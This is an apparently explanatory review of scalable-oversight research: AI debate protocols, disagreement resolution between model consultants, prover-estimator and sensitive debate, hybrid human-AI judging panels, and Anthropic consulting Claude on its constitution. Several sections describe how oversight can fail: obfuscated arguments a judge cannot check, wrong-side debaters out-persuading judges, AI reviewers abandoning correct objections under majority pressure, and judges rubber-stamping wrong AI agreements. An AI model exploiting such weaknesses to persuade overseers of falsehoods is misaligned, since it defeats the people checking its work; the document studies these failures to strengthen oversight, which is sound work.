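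This would not adequately protect a minority that had found a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal. The 12 people would need 28 allies to force a reconsideration, and a lone reviewer would need 39. A facilitator could use the veto, but only after recognising that the objection was right, and the formula would not help with that because its four terms measure approval and representation. An alignment panel would do better to let a single reviewer stop the process until someone answers that reviewer's specific objection.

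The blueprint includes no discussion among AI systems. Zaghouani cites a benchmark study by Kaushal and Singh in which selecting the best of several answers outperformed the best multi-model deliberation protocol by a factor of six and used less compute. The same result is a reason to test whether the blueprint's full design works better than simpler ones. Zaghouani proposes a trial with about 750 participants to compare the full design with human facilitation, plain AI mediation and two reduced versions of the design. The trial would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000, which is cheap for its size.

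### Developers consulting their own models

A developer can also ask a model to comment on the document meant to govern it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have and explains why. Anthropic uses the document in training, which makes it part of an alignment proposal, so consulting a model about it is more relevant here than a discussion of voting ages or transport.

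In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it asked outside experts for feedback and earlier versions of Claude for input. In the constitution's acknowledgements, Anthropic adds that several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. The models therefore did some of the writing and criticism, while people decided what to keep. Claude also uses the constitution to generate training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses.

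Readers can't easily tell what the consultation changed, because neither the announcement nor the acknowledgements identifies a passage that Anthropic revised because of a model's comment. The acknowledgements name the outside commenters but don't specify which Claude models took part. Readers can't compare the models' objections with what Anthropic did about them.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with the document after reflection and hopes to develop more formal ways to find out. It also commits to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests a firmer commitment, under which Anthropic would always ask both Amanda Askell, the document's primary author, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and would announce publicly when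 it overrode either of them.

Claude's approval of a draft constitution is weak evidence that the draft is good, because Anthropic has trained Claude models on constitutional principles since 2023 and the model has a stake in the outcome. A specific objection is more useful, since people can check it whatever its source. For example, if Claude points out that two passages require incompatible behaviour, people can read the passages and judge whether they do. Anthropic could also plant a few such contradictions in a draft and measure how many its models find.

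### The designs compared

Of the six designs, only debate and the joint panel are built to produce a verdict on whether a claim is true. The others produce a text, which people may approve of for many reasons.

| Design | What people do | What AI systems do | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a human judge | Judge | Argue opposing answers and supply facts | Experiments on questions with known answers |
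| Joint panel | Judge and exchange reasons | Judge and exchange reasons | Carro and colleagues, on factual claims |
| Relay between models | Carry and edit messages | Write, criticise and summarise | One unvalidated trial by Robin |
| AI mediator | Give opinions, criticise and rank statements | Draft and revise group statements | Tessler and colleagues, with 5,734 participants; measured agreement, not correctness |
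| Human ratification | Contribute, challenge, veto and ratify | Sort contributions, draft statements and trace clauses | Blueprint by Zaghouani, without results |
| Consulting the governed model | Write, revise and decide | Comment and draft text | Anthropic's own account, with no specific changes identified |

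## Fixed sides or a joint search for the point of disagreement

In a debate with fixed sides, each AI system defends its answer to the end, even if the other system has shown that the answer is wrong. The judge therefore has to choose between two opposing cases. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rule, under which two AI systems look together for the source of their disagreement and either one may change its answer.

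These studies used exam questions and AI judges, so their results may not carry over to alignment proposals or human judges. But they show how much the judge matters under each rule.

### How Disagreement Resolution works

The method borrows from double crux, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for people who disagree. The two people look for a single underlying claim that would change both their minds. In *Double Crux*, Sabien calls his account of the technique "preliminary/tentative".

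In the AI version, two models, which Jiang and colleagues call consultants, answer a question separately. If their answers differ, they go through up to five turns, each with these steps:

1. Each consultant reads the other's latest reasoning and identifies the crux.
2. It revises its confidence in the two answers.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
4. It writes out its reasoning again.
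5. The exchange stops if the answers now match.

Both consultants respond at the same time, so they can switch to each other's answers and still disagree. The judge takes no part until the exchange is over, then gives a final answer and may overrule the consultants even if they agree.

The prompts told each consultant to list every concrete conflict and say who had the stronger argument on each, rather than find a single crux. A conflict is not always a crux, because two reviewers can disagree about a figure that would change neither one's conclusion. The experiment also had no condition in which consultants could change their answers without listing conflicts, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from looking for the crux and how much from letting consultants change their minds.

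### When agreement is better than a debate

The exchange can end with both consultants right, both wrong, or still split. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreement, the judge's accuracy is approximately

P(both right) + P(split) × q,

where q is the chance that the judge chooses correctly after a split. Wrong agreements add nothing.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose both consultants end up right with probability 0.60, both wrong with probability 0.15, and split with probability 0.25, and that the judge picks the right answer in a split with probability q = 0.55. The judge's accuracy is then 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.74. A debate always ends in a split, so its accuracy is q, or 0.55. This comparison assumes the same q in both cases, but q may differ because the questions that still divide the consultants after five turns are probably harder than average.

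A better judge would reverse the result. In this example, when the consultants agree, they are right 80% of the time (0.60 out of 0.75), so a judge who picks the right side of a debate more than 80% of the time should prefer debate. With q at 0.90, Disagreement Resolution has an accuracy of about 0.83 and debate has an accuracy of 0.90.

### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of hard multiple-choice questions: GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (more than 100 subjects). They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, as consultants, and kept the 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Combining the three question sets, two pairs and two judges gave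 12 conditions.

The judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% after debate. Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of the 12 conditions, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
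| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate was a weak baseline here. In seven of the 12 conditions, judges scored below 50% after debate, which is worse than tossing a coin between the two consultants' answers. Unless judges often chose an answer that neither side had defended, the debater defending the wrong answer must have been more convincing in those conditions. The theory behind the formula assumes that this doesn't happen, because it sets q at one half for the weakest possible judge and higher for better ones.

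Double consultancy is a better baseline for measuring what the discussion adds. Each consultant argues alone for five turns, and the judge reads both arguments. Disagreement Resolution beat double consultancy by about 5 points overall, but was about 3 points worse for GPT-4o and Claude.

Always accepting the stronger consultant's answer would have beaten both Disagreement Resolution and debate, but a judge would have to know in advance which consultant was stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods on a subset in which each consultant started out right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% there and debate about 42%. Trusting either consultant throughout would have scored about 50%, so Disagreement Resolution's result is the best evidence in the study that the discussion itself helped to find the right answer.

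Disagreement Resolution beat debate by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude, compared with 21.3 with the other pair. On HLE, it scored about 38% with GPT-4o and Claude, while double consultancy scored about 57%. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, so the outcome depended largely on Claude, which abandoned right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. With the same pair and stronger judges, debate beat Disagreement Resolution by about 3 to 4 points, which fits the formula. All the models in the study predate 2026, and newer consultants might behave differently.

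### What the method takes for granted

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say a dishonest model would be a problem for debate too. Their proof that the method beats debate for weak judges also assumes that the consultants are reasonably calibrated, meaning their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

The results give little support to the assumption about calibration. Consultants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 25%, 50% and 75% and scored by squared error. A "high" rating scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 when the consultant is right and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 scored 0.068 when it corrected a wrong answer and 0.549 when it abandoned a right one, so it must have rated its confidence "high" almost every time in both cases. Jiang and colleagues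 describe the consultants as well calibrated when they move towards the truth, but a model that always gave a "high" rating would produce the same pattern.

The proof guarantees an accuracy of roughly 1 − 8β, where β is this squared error. The smallest error possible on the three-level scale is 0.0625, which gives a guarantee of 0.5. That is the same as guessing, so the theorem doesn't explain the real gains in the experiments.

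The method also needs at least one consultant to start with the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an alignment proposal would work, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The greater danger is that both start out wrong for the same reason. They would then have no disagreement to resolve, and the experiment excluded such cases.

### When the AI systems agree on the wrong answer

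GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreements it judged, although its instructions allowed it to overrule them. The published accuracies imply that more than a third of those agreements were wrong, so the model approved over 200 wrong answers.

The choice of judge hardly mattered under Disagreement Resolution. On the same questions with the same consultants, the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B never differed by more than 4 points, whereas under debate they differed by as much as 22. If a person replaced the AI judge and accepted agreements just as readily, they would be approving results while contributing almost no judgment of their own.

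More scepticism wouldn't necessarily help. With the invented probabilities above, right agreements are four times as common as wrong ones, so on a yes-or-no verdict, overruling agreements improves accuracy only if the person is more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong one as a right one. A person who overrules a third of the wrong agreements and 5% of the right ones gains 5 percentage points of accuracy and loses 3.

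A hybrid protocol should therefore involve the person before the AI systems agree. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the case where the judge takes part in the exchange. At a minimum, the person should see the two original answers and each consultant's reason for changing its answer, because a weak reason may be easier to spot than a wrong conclusion. The person could also ask both consultants a question before an agreement becomes final.

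### Finding the crux in the honesty plan

Before the earlier panel discussed whether the honesty plan would work on a much more capable system, Model A favoured the plan and Model B opposed it. Suppose the two list three conflicts:

- whether a test is informative if the same raters marked the training answers
- whether raters' mistakes would stay rare on questions that only the more capable system can answer
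- whether that system would learn to exploit the mistakes

To find a double crux, a moderator asks each model whether losing a point would change its verdict. Model A concedes the point about the test but still expects the plan to work, since someone could run a better test. The frequency of rater mistakes is a double crux, because Model A would reject the plan if mistakes were common and Model B would accept it if they were reliably rare. Exploitation is a crux only for Model B, because Model A thinks rare mistakes would do little harm even if the system exploited them. The moderator can now set the other two conflicts aside and ask how often raters would be wrong.

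A crux is most useful when the judge can check it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which equals 24 but leaves out a 7. Claude proposed (3 + 3/7) × 7, which also equals 24 and uses all four. Even a judge who could not have found the solution can check whether an answer uses each number once.

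Nobody can check the raters' future mistakes in this way. A laboratory could measure how often non-specialists misjudge answers to specialist questions, but the gap between people and a much more capable system could be far wider than the gap between non-specialists and specialists. Searching for the crux has shortened the dispute, but the person still has to resolve the hardest part.

If Model B gave way on the first turn, the person would get an agreement to accept the plan and might never hear about the raters' mistakes.

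### What debate theory requires of human judgment

Researchers working on the theory of debate try to reduce a large dispute to small claims that a person can judge correctly, but obfuscated arguments make this harder.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he can't say which range to examine because nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could win only because he could always tell which half of the count was wrong.

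*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward if she is right. They repeat the process on that part. A person judges only in the last round, when their answer replaces Bob's next estimate as the standard for whether Alice is right.

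If one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each range a 1% chance of containing it. Alice will most likely pick a range without the factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

But Bob can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026 because the one in an earlier version of their paper had led to an error in the main theorem.

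Their example is whether most studies find that a drug works. If 66 of 99 studies find that it does, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50.

When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects it even if her conclusion is true.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks up her claim and says which parts are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts, and if the argument's ρ exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges only the claim the debate ends on.

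If Alice's original answer is false, each run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her, where d is the number of times they break a claim into parts. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her. The person judges one small claim per run, whereas checking every claim would mean judging about 970,000 if each breaks into 99 parts.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. They show that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whereas the guarantee from Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds on average over many questions.

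Both protocols treat the person's answer to the final small question as correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate assumption. If people share a bias about the final claims, even a perfectly run debate will reproduce it.

Human mistakes may matter even more when developers use debate to train a model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes learning problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every human verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The paper also constructs problems that opposing debaters cannot learn to solve but cooperating debaters can, after a limited number of mistakes. This result supports the idea of a joint search, although it concerns training over many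 questions rather than a verdict on one proposal.

### Whether arguments about alignment are stable

The case for the honesty plan might rest on four claims: raters are right about questions they can check, their mistakes stay rare on harder ones, the system doesn't learn to exploit those mistakes, and results from small models hold for large ones. If the plan needs all four, it fails if any one of them is false. But ρ is only 4, about the same as in the drug example with 66 favourable studies. An argument with few parts can be stable enough for these protocols even if every part is necessary.

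That doesn't make the conclusion safe to rely on. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the plan could have up to a 20% chance of failing. A longer argument with 50 necessary claims would have a ρ of 50. If each of those claims rested on 50 more, a person would have to judge thousands of small claims to have a good chance of finding a flaw.

Developers can make an argument more stable by adding safeguards that back each other up. Suppose a plan has three safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, and it works as long as any two of them hold. Its ρ is 1.5, so its chance of failing is at most 7.5%, compared with at most 15% if it needed all three.

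If the safeguards failed independently, the chance would be only about 0.7%. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on this kind of independence. It is a forum post, and its author says no specialist has checked it. The corrected definition of stability gives 7.5% because it allows for failures that happen together. But if all three safeguards depend on accurate human ratings, the accuracy of those ratings is itself a necessary claim.

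Even a stable argument for the honesty plan may still come down to a prediction about a more capable system that nobody can check.

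## What happened when people deliberated with AI judges

Every debate protocol leaves the final judgment to someone who may get it wrong. Discussing the question with other judges, including AI systems, might help that person. Carro and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tested this. In their experiment, 54.3% of people chose the right answer after reading a debate, and 57.1% did after also deliberating with two AI judges. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the questions were not about alignment proposals.

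### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. There were ten pairs for each of ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

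Each pair relates to a more general question, in this case whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues call people "grounded judges" if they start with the correct general belief and "erroneous judges" if they start with the incorrect one. The general belief makes one answer to the specific question more attractive without settling it. Before the debate, people's general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

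No specialists checked the statements, and at least one is open to dispute. The "correct" general belief about bioprinting is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. An "erroneous" judge on that topic might just be applying a stricter definition.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Each copy had to defend its assigned statement and the general belief behind it to the end. In the supersonic debate, one copy cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

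The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses, mainly by excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after a debate or a consultancy session. There were five conditions:

- In consultancy, a copy of Claude was the consultant and defended an assigned statement.
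- In single-judge debate, the person read a debate alone.
- In the related-question condition, the person read a debate alone and then answered a different question on the same topic.
- In human groups, people read a debate alone, answered, and then discussed it in a chat room with one to three others for 3 to 10 minutes. One of the researchers coordinated the chat with neutral prompts.
- In hybrid rooms, one person read a debate, answered, and then entered a chat room with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, where each participant had three turns of up to 50 words.

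In each hybrid room, the researchers gave one model the correct general belief and the other the incorrect one, and told each to argue for one of the two statements. They didn't tell the participants who they were talking to. The models' arguments were already in the chat when the person arrived. After deliberating, everyone in the human groups and hybrid rooms answered once more.

A hybrid room was therefore more like a second, shorter debate than the earlier panel that reviewed the honesty plan, where each judge began with its own estimate. It tested whether people benefit from hearing two more AI systems disagree, and provided less evidence about whether they benefit from AI colleagues who are trying to find the answer.

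### How accurate people were

| Condition | Verdicts counted | Before (%) | After debate or consultancy (%) | After deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Single-judge debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, related question | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Human groups | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Hybrid rooms | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
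| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

The improvements were statistically significant for single-judge debate and both kinds of voting (p = 0.028 for each, after correction for multiple tests), but the changes in the hybrid rooms and human groups were not.

During deliberation in the hybrid rooms, 15 of the 105 people changed their answers, nine to the right one and six to the wrong one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 61% of the time. In the human groups, six people changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. The net change toward the right answer was 3.6 percentage points higher in the hybrid rooms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13, even without accounting for people in the same room influencing one another.

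The case for debate itself is stronger. After people read a debate alone and answered the same question again, accuracy rose by 16 points in single-judge debate, 11 in human groups and 4 in hybrid rooms. The procedure was the same in all three up to this point. The AI judges can't explain the small gain in the hybrid rooms, because they hadn't appeared yet. Chance probably explains much of the variation, and the single-judge group also had more room to improve because it started about 10 points lower than the others.

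Across the three conditions, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 83 who changed their answers, 58 changed to the right one, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But in every condition, fewer than half of the judges who started out wrong had the right answer after the debates.

Deliberation made people more confident, with little or no gain in accuracy. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 in the human groups and from 71 to 76 in the hybrid rooms. It rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. A laboratory that asked its reviewers how sure they felt after a discussion could easily conclude that the discussion had helped, even if their accuracy had not improved.

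More confident people were still right more often. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, while 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 were. Weighted voting uses this information, but it produced the right answer for only two more groups than a simple majority did (47 of 72, compared with 45).

The voting and deliberation figures aren't directly comparable. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups of three afterwards, from people in the debate and deliberation conditions who had read the same debate, and counted each group's verdict once. The deliberation figures count individuals, whereas a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. Comparing voting with discussion would require a group verdict from the same people before and after they talked.

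### People with firm beliefs about COVID-19

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less clear than the significance tests suggest. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of 9 points (95% confidence interval roughly −6 to +24). The change in accuracy differed by 19 points (interval about 2 to 36), but the debate group's low starting point favors debate on that measure.

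*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o was both the debater and the consultant, and people could question it in either role. Each person judged several claims, which produced 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

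Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream beliefs, who finished at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a gap that was not statistically significant.

In the consultancy results, a single AI adviser changed the minds of 75% of people who started out wrong when it argued for the right answer, and 51% of people who started out right when it argued for the wrong answer. The person on a hybrid panel with only one AI judge might be similarly easy to sway.

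Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of the squared errors described earlier, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

All 68 participants did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful than the average participant and had already practised, which could account for some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy. These differences matter less for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares the same people's answers before and after, although less attentive people might have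 gained less.

The study also had AI judges read debates on the same claims, so we can estimate how often people and AI systems make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, with no special instructions, was right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost exactly as often as people. It agreed with them in 67.9% of sessions. If both accuracies apply to all the sessions compared, the person and the model were both wrong in about 14% of them, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. Only one of the two was wrong in about 32%.

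That leaves many mistakes that one party could in principle correct for the other. But nobody in this study deliberated with an AI judge, so the results don't show whether a conversation would have led to the right answer in those cases.

AI judges were more accurate when the researchers gave them a persona that matched a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With personas, GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. It is unclear why imitating a person who was right 70% of the time should make a model more accurate. Inducing beliefs had a very different effect in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who suggest the two sets of prompts may have differed in how strongly they overrode the models' existing knowledge.

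### What the AI judges did in the hybrid rooms

Debate helped the AI judges in the hybrid rooms, but deliberation then undid most of the benefit.

| Judge in the hybrid rooms | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, correct belief induced | 83.7 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| AI, incorrect belief induced | 22.1 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Person, correct belief | 64.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
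| Person, incorrect belief | 33.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |

Only the first gain, from 83.7% to 98.8%, was statistically significant. People in both groups improved slightly at each stage, but none of their gains was significant.

The AI judges' confidence stayed between 84% and 89% throughout, whether or not they were right. Those with the incorrect belief averaged more than 84% confidence but were right at most a third of the time. A person deliberating with them therefore couldn't have used their confidence to decide which one to believe.

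The published figures are inconsistent in two ways. The 105 people in the hybrid rooms should correspond to 105 AI judges of each kind, but the percentages imply only 86. For example, 98.84% is 85 out of 86, and no whole number out of 105 gives that figure. Some AI answers may have gone unrecorded, or several people may have shared a set of answers, but Carro and colleagues don't explain the difference. The people in the five conditions also add up to 493 rather than 507. Neither inconsistency changes the main findings, but the human and AI rows in the table may not describe the same rooms.

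The two AI judges gave the same answer in 29 of the 86 rooms after the debate, and also in 29 after deliberation. Their accuracies imply that the shared answer was right in 28 of the 29 rooms after the debate, but in only 20 of the 29 after deliberation. Their agreement was excellent evidence when they had reached the same answer independently from opposite starting beliefs, but much weaker evidence after they had talked.

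Carro and colleagues didn't report a group verdict for the hybrid rooms, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. In the other 57 rooms the AI judges disagreed, so under majority rule the person would have cast the deciding vote. If people were as accurate in those rooms as they were overall, a majority vote would have been right about 69% of the time just after the debate and 61% after deliberation. These estimates depend on a design that gave every room one well-informed AI judge and one misinformed one. A laboratory couldn't arrange that for an alignment proposal, because it wouldn't know which belief was correct.

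### Panels made up only of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three or seven AI judges with no people. In some panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In mixed panels, the judges came from a pool of five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each judge had a demographic persona.

The prompts again told each judge what to believe about the general topic. Half the panels had a one-judge majority with the correct belief, and the other half had a one-judge majority with the incorrect belief. Accuracy near 50% was therefore largely a result of the design.

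| AI-only panel | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Three copies | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Seven copies | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Three mixed judges | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven mixed judges | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy by 5 points, a statistically significant drop. Most of the harm occurred in panels where the majority was right at the start. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 went from a right majority to a wrong or missing verdict. Deadlock could account for up to two-thirds of those 24 losses, if all of the deadlocked panels started with a right majority.

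AI judges changed their answers more often when they were in the minority. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. A lone AI reviewer who had found a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal might therefore drop the objection just because the other reviewers disagreed.

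In the three-copy panels without forced agreement, minority judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those who started with an incorrect answer switched to the correct one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more persuasive than truths in such panels, which would threaten the central claim behind debate. But the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the misinformed judges may have held out because their prompt told them to.

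Deliberation improved the mixed seven-judge panels by 6 points, from 58.3% to 64.3%, also a significant change. They had lost 3 points while reading the debate, so they ended only 3 points above where they started. The mixed panels always had both different models and personas, so the benefit could come from either or both. It is also unclear whether they needed to deliberate, because the researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels. Seven copies of Claude that only voted, weighted by confidence, finished at 62.1%.

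These scores mostly reflect how many AI judges the researchers had told to believe something false, so comparing them with the 57.1% for people in the hybrid rooms doesn't show whether an AI panel is better or worse than a hybrid one. The people's mistaken beliefs were their own, but the researchers told the AI judges to answer from an assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge unless the debate gave them strong reasons to change their minds. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have been following its instructions.

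### What the models already knew

Without induced beliefs, the larger AI judges were far more accurate than people, even before they read a debate.

| AI judge, no induced belief | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two models in the hybrid rooms, chose the right statement 85% of the time when working alone, whereas people in those rooms never got above 57%. For these questions, a laboratory that wanted the right answer should have asked a model and ignored both the people and the debate. The hybrid rooms did much worse than the AI-alone baseline described earlier and not clearly better than the people-alone baseline.

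The models did well because the facts were probably in their training data. That data could have covered Concorde, but it can't show whether a new alignment proposal will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. The models' lead over people could therefore be much smaller on an alignment review, or absent. Inducing false beliefs was a reasonable way to stop the models from recalling the answers, but being instructed to be wrong is a different problem from lacking the information.

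Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading a debate. Three much smaller models all lost accuracy, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when that side came second. Anyone who puts a small model on a panel should show it the arguments in both orders and check whether its verdict changes.

### When an AI judge benefits from another AI system

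The results for AI judges are mixed, so it is unclear when a second AI system helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, so it never had to attack a solution it found correct.

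They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. The judge in the earlier example who rejects all 100 plans would have a macro-F1 of only 41%, despite 70% accuracy.

Adding a critic improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. The smallest of these gains seems less reliable, because it halved to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is also the more dangerous mistake in an alignment review.

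Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that benefited from debate, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one pair that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% when a critic took part. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and two of them met neither condition.

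The first condition helps explain why deliberation did so little in the hybrid rooms. The two AI judges argued for different statements with about equal confidence, so overall they didn't push the person towards the truth. To benefit, the person had to work out which judge was right, which was the same problem the debate had already posed. If a hybrid panel used the same two models without induced beliefs, the person would benefit from them on any question where the models were better informed.

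It is harder to say whether the person would check the models' claims. Participants in the hybrid rooms were told not to look anything up, so they could only test the arguments for consistency. Reviewers of the honesty plan could ask for the raw test results, as Dana did in the earlier example, and most of a human reviewer's value may come from doing so.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first message produced all of the benefit. Judges who read only that message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This is consistent with the finding that deliberation made little difference in the human groups, where people had already read six debate turns before they began to talk. A laboratory might get most of the benefit from one independent critique, with far less effort than a discussion requires. That may not hold for alignment proposals,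 because the programming and logic tasks had solutions that a judge could check directly.

A stronger judge also gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as capable as the debaters, the critic's benefit fell from 14 points to about 3. The new judge scored 80.5% without a critic, slightly below the 83.3% that the weaker judge reached with one.

### How many people a fair comparison needs

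None of the human conditions was large enough to detect a modest benefit from adding AI judges. Suppose that 55% of people reach the right verdict in human groups and 65% do in hybrid rooms. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% two-sided significance test, the number of people needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 370.

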